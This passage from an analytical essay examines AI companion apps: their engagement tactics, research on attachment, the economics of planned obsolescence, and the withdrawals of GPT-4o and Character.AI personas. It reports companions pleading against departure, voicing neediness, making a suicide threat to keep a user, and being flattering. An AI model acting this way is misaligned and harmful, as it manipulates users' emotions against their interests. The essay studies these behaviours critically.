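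Companion apps can also use the character to make sales. Replika shows the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens, and the companion expresses pleasure when the user buys things for it. Paradot tells new users that their character is forming memories, then shows an upgrade offer when they tap to see those memories. Relationship levels work more gradually. Paradot, for example, awards "relationship points", which make activity in the app look like growing closeness.

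Rauh and colleagues also told each companion that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi asked them not to go and said it would miss them deeply. Replika and Linky asked for a reason. HiWaifu's character was mildly reproachful but walked away, and Paradot generated only a picture of a blank face. These are single replies, so they show what the apps can produce but not how often they produce it.

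The count of 276 covers only a new user's first sessions, and it doesn't measure whether any of the patterns changed what a user did. Annotators also disagreed about where selling becomes manipulation. For the patterns that fitted no existing category, they disagreed in 12% of cases, twice the average rate. One dispute was over a character that thanked the user for a purchase.

### Companions that need looking after

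Chen and Hiniker interviewed sixteen people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions when they were 18 to 25. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. The participants' accounts cover months or years of use, which the audits could not.

Several participants described companions that seemed to need reassurance. One woman said that hers kept asking whether she really loved him, and that no answer satisfied him. When a man mentioned being tired of studying, his companion said it was afraid he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he began to comfort it. Another participant wanted to leave Kindroid but went back because the characters seemed so lifelike. Even without pleading, conversations were hard to finish because the companions ended each turn with a question.

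In the worst case, a character on Character.AI threatened suicide when a woman tried to end their relationship. She said the threat scared her and she was reluctant to try another AI relationship. Another user had based the character on a mentally ill figure from a novel, so the threat may have come from the role rather than any plan to retain her. Even so, Character.AI hosted the character and ran the model behind it.

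Chen and Hiniker attribute such behavior to companies' profit motive, but interviews can't establish why a model produced a reply. Six of the sixteen interviewees used general assistants, and the companion whose replies expressed a fear of abandonment ran on ChatGPT. Model training or the user's own instructions could cause the same behavior without anyone designing a companion to retain customers. The study also can't show how common the behavior is, because Chen and Hiniker recruited through online communities and approached people who had already posted about their relationships.

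In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) offers a theory of why these appeals might work. Psychologists distinguish an attachment system, which moves people to seek comfort when they are distressed, from a caregiving system, which moves them to comfort others in distress. A celebrity or a treasured object can engage the first but rarely the second. An AI companion can engage both by consoling the user at some times and expressing loneliness at others. Leaving then means losing a source of comfort and abandoning someone who appears to need help. De Freitas calls this "caregiving-system capture" and suggests that older people who have lost family or pets may be especially susceptible.

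The interviews fit this theory, but the farewell experiments give it little support. Guilt explained none of the extra engagement, and "I need you" was the least effective of the five tactics. De Freitas can reply that nobody feels responsible for a chatbot after fifteen minutes, and the theory predicts that appeals for care work better on people who are already attached. An experiment could test this by building attachment over several weeks before the companion makes its appeal. The theory also predicts that people who feel responsible for a companion will have less care left for other people, even after allowing for how much comfort they get from it. De Freitas presents no test of either prediction.

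### Selecting replies for engagement

A company can increase engagement without writing any tactic into a persona. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), researchers at Chai, one of the apps in the farewell audit, trained a second model on user behavior to score replies by how likely they were to keep a conversation going. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message, and the app sent the highest-scoring one. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%.

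The 2023 experiment's large advantage over the later studies is that it measured whether real customers came back, though not whether they were better off. This kind of scoring model doesn't distinguish a funnier reply from a needier one if both keep people typing, and training on user feedback generally has the same problem. Yet two years later Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five commercial apps, so selecting for engagement doesn't necessarily lead to needy goodbyes. Perhaps such goodbyes don't score well, or perhaps Chai had changed its system by then.

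### Randomized trials of relationship-seeking AI

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative trials of how warm, relationship-seeking behavior affects people over time. The researchers directly adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to turn relationship-seeking up or down by degrees. At the high end, the model joked, expressed emotions, claimed life experiences and showed a personal interest in the user, while at the low end it was formal and distant. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

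In the first session, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because participants had come to like the colder versions more. They never found the warmer versions more helpful than the colder ones.

Attachment showed the opposite pattern. Separation distress, which Kirk and colleagues measured as sadness when the conversations ended, was 6 points higher with the warmer versions. It rose over the month in every group, but faster with the warmer versions, and most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. People who had talked to the warmer versions were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, though a single conversation had no such effect. The feeling that the AI understood them declined from week to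 week.

The warmer versions had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. They improved people's mood right after a conversation, but that benefit also shrank with repetition. Kirk and colleagues found that participants assigned to discuss personal matters ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a divergence between wanting and liking, which psychologists associate with dependence. They classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. Because they sorted people by the direction of their individual trends, chance alone would put a fair number in that group. The comparison between versions is more reliable. For every 23 people who talked to a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more person showed the pattern. When the conversations were also personal, there was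 one more for every 11 people.

These effects are modest, but they came from short daily chats with a plain text model that had no avatar, purchases or pleading goodbyes. Access to earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes, which is weak evidence against the idea that memory makes companions habit-forming, though a month may be too short to tell. The trial also can't show that warmth retains customers, because participants had agreed to a schedule, and Kirk and colleagues recorded their intentions rather than what they did once they were free to stop.

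Whether people choose an AI or are assigned to one may affect how much they benefit from it more than how strongly they are drawn to it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that such support helps more when people have chosen it, but shifts their preferences even when they haven't. Among other things, participants said whether they would rather share a significant emotional experience with a human stranger or an AI companion.

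In Kirk and colleagues' trial, engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking, and the warmest version put people off. This may be the trial's most useful result for a company designing a persona. The typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway from neutral to that peak. The warmer versions were most appealing in the first few weeks, which also suits companies because subscribers are most likely to leave at the renewal that comes just afterwards.

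## Durability and the theory of durable goods

A provider earns money from an engaging persona only while running it, but may not gain by keeping the same persona for long. Economists have studied a general version of this problem since at least the 1960s, in durable goods such as cars, office machines and textbooks. These goods last for many periods, so the units a company sells today compete with those it sells later. The theory explains why a company may want its products to have short lives, and why that motive can vanish when customers rent instead of buying.

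### A monopolist that competes with itself

*Durability and Monopoly* (Coase, 1972) argued that a company without rivals still faces competition from its own later sales. A VoxEU summary of Coase's ideas gives the example of one person who owns all the land in the United States. The owner would like to sell part of it at a high price and keep the rest off the market. But after the first sales, the owner can make more money by selling some of the remaining land at a lower price. Buyers who expect the price to fall will wait. Coase concluded that a seller who can cut the price at any moment has to charge the competitive price from the start, which economists call the Coase conjecture.

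The seller has a commitment problem. It would earn more if it could bind itself not to cut the price later, but it can't, so buyers expect a cut and pay less now. *The Leasing Monopolist* (Wiley, Rasmusen and Ramseyer, 1990) lists three remedies that Coase described. The seller can lease the product, make it less durable, or promise to buy it back at a set price. A buyback promise works because, if the seller later cut the price, buyers would return their old units and the seller would have to pay the set price for them.

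### A two-period example

Bulow (1982), in *Durable-Goods Monopolists*, turned Coase's argument into a two-period model. In a simple version, a device works for two years and costs nothing to make. People differ in how much they would pay for a year's use, and when Q devices are in use, a year's use rents for p = 100 − Q dollars. A dollar next year is worth the same as a dollar today.

A company that rents out Q devices earns Q(100 − Q) dollars a year. Its income is highest when Q is 50 and the rent is $50, which brings in $2,500 a year, or $5,000 over two years.

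For a company that sells the devices, it is easiest to start with the second year. Suppose it has already sold q₁ devices to the people who value them most. If it now sells q₂ more, the price is 100 − q₁ − q₂, and its income for the year is

q₂(100 − q₁ − q₂).

This is highest when q₂ = (100 − q₁)/2, and the second-year price is then also (100 − q₁)/2.

Someone who buys in the first year gets that year's use, which is worth 100 − q₁ to the least keen buyer, and also avoids having to pay the second-year price. The company can therefore charge

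(100 − q₁) + (100 − q₁)/2 = 1.5(100 − q₁).

Its income over both years is

1.5q₁(100 − q₁) + (100 − q₁)²/4.

The slope of this expression is 100 − 2.5q₁, which reaches zero at q₁ = 40. The company sells 40 devices at $90 and then 30 more at $30, for a total of $3,600 + $900 = $4,500. The fortieth buyer, who values a year's use at $60, gains $30 either by buying at once ($120 of use for $90) or by waiting ($60 of use for $30).

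A company that could bind itself to sell nothing in the second year would sell 50 devices at $100 and earn the full $5,000. Merely announcing the plan wouldn't work, because buyers would expect the company, having sold 50 devices, to sell another 25 at $25 in the second year. They would therefore pay only $75 in the first year, and the company would earn $4,375 in total.

The company can also recover the $5,000 by making a device that lasts one year. No one then has a working device at the start of the second year, so the company sells 50 devices a year at $50 each. This is planned obsolescence, which means deliberately shortening a product's useful life to sell a replacement.

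| What the company does | First year | Second year | Company's income | Buyers' gain after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rents out a two-year device | 50 at $50 | 50 at $50 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| Sells a two-year device and cannot commit | 40 at $90 | 30 more at $30 | $4,500 | $3,250 |
| Sells a two-year device under a binding promise | 50 at $100 | None | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| Sells a one-year device | 50 at $50 | 50 at $50 | $5,000 | $2,500 |

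The company gains $500 from the shorter life, while buyers lose $750. If the devices cost money to make, making them twice would also be wasteful.

### How general Coase's result is

The two-period example may understate the problem, because the company can't cut its price until half the product's life has passed. The loss can grow if the company has more frequent chances to cut. But the conclusion that the monopolist loses all its power over price requires much stronger assumptions than those in the example.

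The Coase conjecture assumes that each extra unit costs the same to make. Kahn (1986), in *The Durable Goods Monopolist and Consistency with Increasing Costs*, showed that if costs rise with output, the seller eventually supplies the efficient total, but more slowly than is efficient. The conjecture also assumes that no single buyer affects the market. According to Bagnoli, Salant and Swierzbinski (1989), in *Durable-Goods Monopoly with Discrete Demand*, the conjecture fails with a finite number of buyers, and so does the claim that renting is always more profitable than selling. In Karp (1995), *Depreciation Erodes the Coase Conjecture*, when the product depreciates, the competitive outcome is only one of several that are possible.

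Sellers can also build a reputation for holding their prices, or promise in a contract to hold them. For these reasons, Waldman (2004, *Antitrust Perspectives for Durable-Goods Markets*) thinks the problem Coase identified seldom appears in its original form in real markets. Waldman expects it more often in decisions that are hard to put into a contract, such as how much to spend on research and when to release a new product. These are also the decisions that matter most for a persona.

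### Whether a monopolist shortens a product's life

An obvious objection to the popular idea of planned obsolescence is that customers pay less for things that break. The economist Peter Swan built this objection into a theory in the early 1970s. As Waldman explains it, Swan assumed that customers care only about the amount of service they get, as someone buying light bulbs might care only about hours of light. A monopolist keeps the price up by supplying too few hours, but it gains nothing by wasting money on the hours it does supply, so it picks the bulb with the lowest cost per hour of light, which has the efficient durability.

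Bulow, in *An Economic Theory of Planned Obsolescence* (1986), accepted the reasoning but pointed out that it holds only if the company keeps to its original plan. A seller that can't commit will produce more in the second period than it would have promised to. Each surviving old unit then adds to the loss, because the seller ignores how new sales lower the value of units it no longer owns. In the example above, if s devices survive into the second year, the total rental value of the devices in use that year is 2,500 − s²/4. With no survivors the company loses nothing, and with 40 it loses $400. The other $100 of the $500 gap comes from selling 40 devices in the first year instead of 50.

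Bulow also worked out a case with production costs. Demand is again p = 100 − q in each of two periods. A unit costs $20 to make in the first period, whatever its durability, and $10 in the second. A company that rents makes 45 units that all survive, and earns $4,050. A company that sells makes 40 units, lets half of them fail even though durable ones would cost no more, and then makes 35 new ones. It earns $3,725. Buyers are $287.50 better off than under renting, but buyers and the company together are $37.50 worse off. So a rule that forces a monopolist to sell can weaken its power over customers and still cause a net loss.

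Bulow's result reverses if the cost of an extra unit falls very steeply as output rises. The seller then makes its product too durable. A more common exception is competition. A customer who still owns a working product won't buy a rival's, so a company with rivals has a reason to make its products last. In one of Bulow's examples, where every level of durability costs the same per unit of service, a monopolist makes a product that fails after one period. With two competing companies, 60% of units survive, and the share approaches 100% as more companies enter. The same companies would earn more if they could agree to shorten their products' lives.

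Bulow's evidence is thin. As IBM and Xerox faced more competition between 1970 and 1983, sales, as opposed to rentals, rose from 27% to 58% of IBM's revenue and from 22% to 46% of Xerox's. This fits the theory, since selling a product, like making it durable, leaves customers owning its future service. But Bulow lists several other explanations, including tax changes. Another may be Xerox's settlement of a government case that attacked its lease-only policy. Xerox settled in 1975, as Wiley and colleagues note, and its sales share didn't rise until after that year.

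Swan's assumption about service is also a problem, because no number of old toasters is equivalent to a new one. Waldman, and separately Igal Hendel and Alessandro Lizzeri, therefore built models in which each person uses one unit at a time and units get worse with age. In these models, a monopolist makes its product less durable than is efficient, even without a commitment problem. People who care a lot about quality could buy a used unit instead of a new one, so they will pay more for a new one when used units are worse.

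### New versions and upgrades

Bulow conceded that durability is only part of planned obsolescence, and perhaps the smaller part. Companies also make old products obsolete by releasing new ones, or by making new ones incompatible with the old. Textbook publishers do this when they revise a book in a way that makes the previous edition hard to use in class.

Waldman (1996), in *Planned Obsolescence and the R&D Decision*, showed that Coase's logic also applies to new versions that make old units less valuable. Suppose 100 people have bought a product, and a new version would bring in $300 from new customers, cost $100 to develop, and reduce the value of each old unit by $3. The company already has the first buyers' money, so it considers only its $200 gain and releases the new version. But if the first buyers expected this, they paid $3 less each, or $300 in all, which leaves the company $100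 worse off than if it could have promised not to develop the new version. A company that rents out the product would lose that $300 in rent when it released the new version, so it would decide against it.

The problem concerns upgrades that benefit the seller less than they hurt existing owners. If the new version in the example brought in $600, releasing it would be worthwhile even after counting the loss on old units.

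Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole (1998) studied how a company should price upgrades. In their model, which Waldman summarizes, products never wear out, the company sells a better version in the second period, and customers differ in how much they value quality. The old version limits the price of the new one. Suppose someone would get $10 of value from the old version over the coming year and $15 from the new one. If they already own the old version, the upgrade is worth only $5 to them, while a newcomer with the same tastes would pay up to $15. This is one reason companies offer trade-in discounts. A company can also profit from buying back old units, because having fewer used units on the market raises the price of new ones.

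Nobody can resell a relationship with a persona, so the second-hand part of the analysis hardly applies. Old and new versions still compete, because each user compares the upgrade with the companion they already have. Unlike a carmaker, a provider that hosts the old version can switch it off. The owner in the example would then be willing to pay up to $15 for the new one.

### Changing a product after the sale

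Until recently, a manufacturer had little access to a product after selling it. *From Planned to Dynamic Obsolescence* (Arbuzov, Kerman and Tenev, 2025) models a company that can shorten a product's life after the sale with a software update. Durability in the model is the share of units that still work in the second period. The company chooses it at the start and can then try to lower it. The attempt may fail, with a known probability, because a public outcry or a regulator may force the company to back down.

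If small reductions in durability cost almost nothing, the company always attempts one, since every failed unit is a chance to sell another. But it earns less than it would if it couldn't change the product. In one numerical example, a company that can't change its product sells it for $8.75, and 75% of units survive. If the company can instead attempt an update that has an even chance of succeeding, it tries to lower survival to 50%. Buyers anticipate this and pay about $8.13, and the company's profit over both periods is $9.25 instead of $10.25.

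In this version of the model, customers do equally well on average in both cases because the lower price compensates them for the risk, but those whose product fails early are worse off than they would have been. In an earlier model by Ramesh Shankar, which Arbuzov and colleagues discuss, a company would instead make old units completely obsolete or leave them alone. Shankar attributes partial slowdowns, like those of older iPhones, to technical limits. The two models explain phone slowdowns differently, but in both a seller may want to shorten the life of something it has already sold.

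Arbuzov and colleagues found that a seller will not reduce a product's durability if even a small reduction is expensive enough. This is at least possible for most products, but much less likely for a persona that runs on the provider's own computers, because the provider saves money by ending service.

### A subscription is a rental

Most people who pay for a companion app pay by the month. In the theory's terms they are renting, which removes the particular motive for short product life that Coase and Bulow identified. A company renting 50 devices at $50 each could attract one more customer by cutting the rent to $49. It would gain $49 from the new customer and lose $1 from each of the other 50, so it has no reason to cut. It also has no reason to sabotage the product, because nobody owns a unit that competes with its next one. If a persona gets worse in August, the provider bears part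 of the loss through cancellations that month.

Companies did not necessarily adopt subscriptions to solve Coase's problem. Wiley and colleagues studied the United Shoe Machinery Corporation, which for decades only leased its most important machines, and concluded that most of its leasing practices were simply efficient. Companion providers also have an ordinary reason to charge monthly, since they pay their own costs every month.

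The result also assumes that everyone pays the same rent. A companion provider can identify each user and send a discount to anyone who cancels or declines to subscribe. If keen users learn that waiting a month lowers the price from $50 to $30, they will wait, and the commitment problem returns even under a subscription.

Renting leads a company towards efficient durability, which may be well short of permanence. Swan's reasoning implies that a provider that rents out a persona keeps it for as long as that is the cheapest way to supply what subscribers pay for. The provider also responds most to subscribers who are close to leaving. A subscriber who is heartbroken by a change but keeps paying the same fee costs the provider nothing, so a change can be profitable even when it harms devoted users more than it benefits everyone else.

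### Motives that survive the subscription

A provider with several price tiers still has a reason to limit its older personas. Suppose a subscriber gets $10 of value a month from an old persona and $15 from a new one. If the old persona remains available for $5, the subscriber gains $5 from it and will pay at most $10 for the new one. If the provider withdraws the old persona, it can charge this subscriber up to $15. But it loses anyone who would pay for the old persona and not for the new one at the higher price, so withdrawal is profitable only if enough users are willing to switch. Making the cheaper persona worse, for instance by giving it less memory, has a similar effect and loses fewer subscribers.

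One-off purchases, such as a voice or a set of outfits for a character, are outright sales. The user pays in advance for service over an unknown period, and the provider has little financial reason to keep the items working except to win later purchases and renewals. A lifetime plan makes the incentive worse. If a user pays $120 once and costs $4 a month to serve, the provider has spent the whole payment after 30 months and would save money from then on by closing the service. An annual plan creates a smaller version of the same problem, because the provider already has the money and doesn't face a renewal until the year ends.

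A companion toy or pendant that sends speech to its maker's servers brings in money once but needs support for years. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a close parallel from home automation, in which owners of Revolv hubs lost a "lifetime" subscription and were offered a full refund only after a public backlash. Device makers also have the replacement motive, since a customer whose companion stops working may buy the next model.

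The cost of running old versions also gives providers a reason to retire them. Suppose 10,000 subscribers use an old persona, each brings in a margin of $6 a month, and 5% of them would leave if the provider moved them to a newer one. Keeping the old persona preserves the margin on 500 people, or $3,000 a month. If running it separately adds more than that to the provider's costs, a provider that looks only at these subscribers will retire it. For 100,000 subscribers, the limit would be $30,000 a month. Personas with few users are therefore most at risk of being retired, however attached those users are.

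### Motives that subscriptions create

A provider that rents out a persona has reasons to change it that a seller wouldn't have. The provider saves money on every reply by moving the persona to a cheaper base model, whereas a company that has sold a machine saves nothing when the owner runs it less efficiently. If a cheaper model saves $1 a month on the earlier $10-a-month subscriber, the margin rises from $6 to $7, and the provider gains unless monthly churn rises from 10% to more than 11.7%. A slight loss of warmth or memory might well raise churn by less than that, particularly if the provider doesn't announce the change.

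A provider can also gain by waiting until a user has switching costs, meaning that the user would have to give up money, time, memory or attachment to move elsewhere. The provider can then raise the price or let quality slip by somewhat less than those costs without losing the user. In the two-period example, renters start each year with no such ties, so renting protects them better than it protects someone with a long-standing companion.

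The same ties give the provider a strong reason to preserve whatever creates them. A subscription provider earns money from satisfied users for as long as they stay, whereas the seller of a one-off product worries that satisfied owners will never buy again. Which of these forces is stronger depends on how much users stay loyal because of the particular features the provider wants to change.

### How a persona differs from a machine

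Personas don't wear out, because a copy of a base model works as well after ten years as on the first day, although it may face competitive obsolescence if rivals release better ones. If a company sells a persona outright, the lack of wear weakens its incentive to let the persona last. Eric Bond and Larry Samuelson, whose work Waldman reviews, found that wear and replacement sales ease Coase's problem. Since a persona doesn't wear out, the seller has to create replacement demand by releasing new versions or ending service. Under a subscription, the lack of wear slightly strengthens the incentive to keep a persona going, since the provider never has to repair or rebuild the character.

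The standard model also does not allow for a product that becomes more valuable to a person as they use it, as a persona with a memory can. Suppose a user gets $10 of value from the first year and $15 from the second if the same persona continues, but only $10 if a new one starts without those memories. A subscription provider can capture some of the extra $5 through a higher price or a better chance of renewal, so it has a stronger incentive to make the persona last. The growth in value also makes upgrades harder to sell. A newcomer would prefer a new persona worth $12 in its first year to an old one worth $10, but the established user would prefer the old one, which is now worth $15 to them. A provider that wants to move everyone to the new persona may therefore have to withdraw the old one.

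If the user's history moves to the new version, and the extra $5 comes from the history alone, the provider has a reason to preserve the history but no particular reason to preserve the base model. If users also value the old model's manner, keeping the history won't be enough to satisfy them.

A product that grows more valuable to its users can also deter customers. In a footnote, Bulow considers an addictive product, for which early sales raise later demand, and argues that charging addicted customers a high price later wouldn't make up for the sales lost to people who never try it. This argument depends on people foreseeing the addiction. Newspaper readers foresaw their own inertia and avoided trials that renewed automatically, but someone who tries a free companion out of curiosity may not expect to become attached.

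A persona also differs from the goods in Coase's and Bulow's models because it costs the provider money for as long as it exists. In those models, the seller decides once how durable to make a product and pays nothing after it leaves the factory. A persona's provider in effect decides every month whether to keep it running. This weakens the incentive to make a persona last, especially when users have already paid. A provider has a reason to keep serving a subscriber who pays $10 a month and costs $4, but it would save money by ending service to someone who has already bought a lifetime plan. This doesn't apply to a persona that runs on the user's own hardware, because the provider doesn't pay for the computing.

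Finally, buyers can test how a persona talks today, but they can't check whether the provider will keep it for ten years or replace it next month. Bulow deliberately sets aside products whose durability buyers can't observe, because customers then assume that every product is shoddy, and a company that builds a better one can't charge more for it. The same problem weakens the incentive to make personas last. A provider that intends to keep a character running for years will have trouble charging more for it unless it can make a promise that buyers believe.

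If customers are too trusting, the incentive is weaker still. In the earlier example of the two-year device, if buyers believe the company's promise to make no further sales, it can sell 50 devices at $100, then break the promise and sell another 25 at $25. It earns $5,625, more than the $5,000 it could earn by renting or by keeping a binding promise. Unlike companies in the models with foresighted buyers, this company would prefer not to be bound by its promise, at least until its customers learn from experience.

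The value of future business may restrain a provider. Wolitzky (2010) studies a seller that is tempted to take the money and not deliver, and finds that it may still do quite well if the future is important enough. A monthly subscription helps because customers pay a little at a time and can stop when the provider disappoints them. The restraint is weakest in a company that is running out of money, because it has little future business to protect.

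## Why personas are withdrawn

A provider may have a motive to shorten a persona's life and still withdraw it for another reason. Two recent cases, OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o and the bankruptcy of Character.AI, provide enough evidence to test the possible reasons against each other.

### Five causes

Besides planned obsolescence and the cost of running old versions, there are three other reasons why a persona might end. In competitive obsolescence, the product loses value because rivals release better ones, even if the provider makes no decision to retire it. Providers also withdraw personas for safety, in response to harm or to objections from a regulator or court. And a company that can't pay its debts may have to close personas that people love and pay for.

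| Cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Planned obsolescence | The replacement costs extra, and many people still wanted the old persona | Users get the successor at no extra charge |
| Competitive obsolescence | Users were leaving for other companies' products while the old one stayed the same | Users left only after the provider hid or removed the persona |
| Cost saving | Keeping the persona costs more than the lost customers would have brought in | The provider turns down users who offer to pay the full cost |
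| Safety | Reports of harm came first, and the withdrawal covers the people or uses at risk | The provider goes on selling the same thing to similar people |
| Insolvency | The whole company is losing money, and popular personas are at risk along with unpopular ones | The company is healthy and closes a single persona |

A provider can withdraw a persona for several reasons at once. If rivals draw most users away from the persona, revenue from the few who remain may not cover the cost of running it, and the provider then closes it to save money. It helps to ask whether the provider would have kept the persona if one of these causes had been absent. A company's explanation is weak evidence, since any company would rather announce an improvement than a cost cut. Prices, usage figures and financial accounts are more reliable.

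Character.AI is an example of withdrawal for safety. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that in 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, while adults kept theirs. Giving up part of its audience is hard to explain as a way to make money, but the company also faced lawsuits and regulators, so its concern for teenagers is hard to separate from its concern about liability. A change in the law can also force a provider to withdraw personas, as may have happened when Chinese users lost companions after national rules changed.

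### How fast base models lose their customers

The best data on competitive obsolescence come from Zhang, Zhang and Xu's *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). They used archived copies of the OpenRouter site to reconstruct its weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026. OpenRouter is a marketplace that resells access to base models from almost every major developer. Its buyers are mostly application developers, who can switch models by changing one string of text in their code.

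A base model version doesn't change after its release, and its price seldom does, so if its share of the marketplace's revenue falls, the cause must be mostly changes in the alternatives. Buyers need a few weeks to adopt a new version, so the study took each version's share in its fourth week as the starting point and followed it for a year. For "frontier" versions, those in the top tenth for capability at release, the median share halved within twelve weeks and was about 4% after a year.

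A version's share can fall much faster than its income. Spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale at the end of that year brought in only 8% less than near the start. But OpenRouter probably grew faster than the market as a whole. If spending had grown only as fast as the largest developers' revenue, the median version's income would have fallen by 67–78%.

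To work out who took the lost share, Zhang, Zhang and Xu used versions at least 26 weeks old with an unchanged price as a baseline, and assumed that their appeal stayed constant. If these versions lose 5% of their combined share in a week, the alternatives must have become correspondingly more attractive, and the sales records show which ones gained. They estimated that newer versions from rival companies took about four fifths of the share that a frontier version lost in its first year, while the developer's own newer versions took 10–14%.

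Those figures rest on the assumption that a buyer of one OpenAI model is no more likely than anyone else to choose another OpenAI model next. When the researchers relaxed this assumption, the share of the loss attributed to a developer's own newer versions rose to about a third, while the rivals' share stayed close to four fifths. The two shares can add up to more than the whole loss because the method also counts a gain in the old version's appeal, which offsets some of the loss. The rivals' share drops to 53% when the fixed point is versions at least a year old, although few versions that old existed early in the data.

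A frontier version's share of use halves in 9 weeks for programming and in 29 weeks for role-play. The role-play figure is rough because people keep adopting a new version for role-play during much of its first year, so the average mixes growth with decline. Once the decline begins, it is faster than this average.

The buyers in the study are developers who chose a marketplace built for switching, and the data leave out ChatGPT and other apps that model developers run themselves, so the study doesn't measure what companion subscribers want. But a companion company that rents its base model is a similar kind of buyer, so the study is relevant to how often the model behind a persona changes. In 28 role-play and creative-writing apps, a frontier version's share of the app's use fell by about 4% a week, compared with about 9% in coding apps. At 4% a week, the share halves in about four months.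 Some of the 28 apps may let users choose the model, but in others the operator switches it for everyone.

Developers keep old versions on sale long after most buyers have left. Across 141 versions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, the median time from release to end of service was sixteen months. The developer typically announced the closing date after eleven months, when the version had 2.5% of its peak share. This fits poorly with planned obsolescence as a general explanation, because a company that wanted to force replacement sales would gain most by acting while the old version still had many customers. Consumer apps, however, usually switch everyone to the new model on the day of its release, as Zhang, Zhang and Xu point out.

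### GPT-4o, from removal to retirement

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without notice, as Willison (2025) recorded at the time in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. GPT-4o dated from May 2024 and had become the default for most ChatGPT users. Once an account had GPT-5, any old GPT-4o conversation opened in the new model. Developers who used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software call its models, kept their access.

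One aim of withdrawing GPT-4o was to remove the menu for choosing a model. Willison notes that many people had stayed with it only because it was the default, and so had missed a year of improvements. Others had chosen it for its manner, and they protested at once.

On August 8, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers and to "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By August 12 all paying users had it back, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal. Free users did not get it back. Altman also said OpenAI was offering GPT-4.5, another older model, only on its Pro plan because "it costs a lot of GPUs", the chips that run the models.

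On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave users fifteen days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had improved personalities and settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It also said that retiring older models would let it focus on the ones most people used. The API again stayed unchanged for the time being.

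Even if the 0.1% figure is accurate, it can give a poor idea of demand. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so 0.1% could mean several hundred thousand people. Only paying users could choose GPT-4o, yet the figure appears to count all users. If one user in twenty paid, GPT-4o's share among those able to choose it would have been 2%. A daily count also misses people who talked to it once or twice a week. And OpenAI had already reduced the model's use by closing it to free users and making GPT-5 the default. Few people were using GPT-4o by January, but the figure doesn't show how many would have used it without those changes.

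### Whether OpenAI planned GPT-4o's obsolescence

The charge of planned obsolescence rests on four premises: that GPT-4o could have kept working, that OpenAI chose to withdraw it, that withdrawing it brought in money from replacement sales, and that OpenAI withdrew it for that money.

GPT-4o could have kept working, since OpenAI continued to run it for developers. OpenAI also chose the withdrawal dates in August and February, and no outside event forced them.

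The charge is weak in its premise about replacement sales. Subscribers moved to the newer models without paying extra, and free users got GPT-5 at no cost. OpenAI offered its old and new models within the same plan, so it could not collect a higher price from people who switched, and it lost the fees of anyone who canceled in protest.

OpenAI did gain a way to earn money from the change when it brought GPT-4o back in August 2025, because people who had used the model for free now had to subscribe to get it. But they were paying for the old product, and OpenAI withdrew it after six months. A company that wanted this income would have kept selling it.

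That leaves little support for the claim that OpenAI retired GPT-4o to force people to buy something new. It had a better opportunity to do so in August, when most users were still on GPT-4o, but within a day it reversed its decision to withdraw the model. OpenAI seems more likely to have misjudged how much people cared about the model. An internal forecast that the retirement would push subscribers to a more expensive plan could support the original claim.

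Critics could argue more broadly that OpenAI wanted everyone on GPT-5 for reasons other than a sale, such as a simpler product or impressive adoption figures. This may well be true, and a user loses the companion either way. But these motives differ from the one in Bulow's theory, and a rule against profiting from replacement sales wouldn't address them.

Cost saving fits the facts better. ChatGPT subscribers pay a flat fee, while API customers pay for what they use, which would explain why OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but kept it available to developers. With few people still using GPT-4o, the subscriptions at stake may have brought in less than it cost to maintain a separate model in ChatGPT. This remains an inference because OpenAI published neither its costs nor its losses from cancellations, but Altman's remark about GPT-4.5 confirms that the company limits access to older models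 based on cost.

Safety may have contributed. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, and shortly before the August removal it wrote, in a post that Willison quotes, that the model sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". But OpenAI gave no safety reason in January, and it had restored the model to paying users, who could become just as dependent on it as other users. This counts against safety as the main cause, though a company that could face legal claims has reason not to call its own product unsafe.

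Competition had already made GPT-4o obsolete for many developers. On OpenRouter, its share of revenue reached 18% and then fell below 1% within a year of its launch, as rivals released new models. In ChatGPT, users mostly moved to OpenAI's own newer models, partly because OpenAI moved them. Competition probably explains why OpenAI needed GPT-5, but it doesn't explain why people who still preferred GPT-4o had to give it up.

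### Why Character.AI ran into trouble

Character.AI's characters were at risk because the company was losing money. According to PYMNTS, it spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, or about $7 million a month, while its monthly revenue was just over $5.3 million. Revenue would have had to rise by about a third to cover computing alone. Computing made up 45% of all costs, according to *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026).

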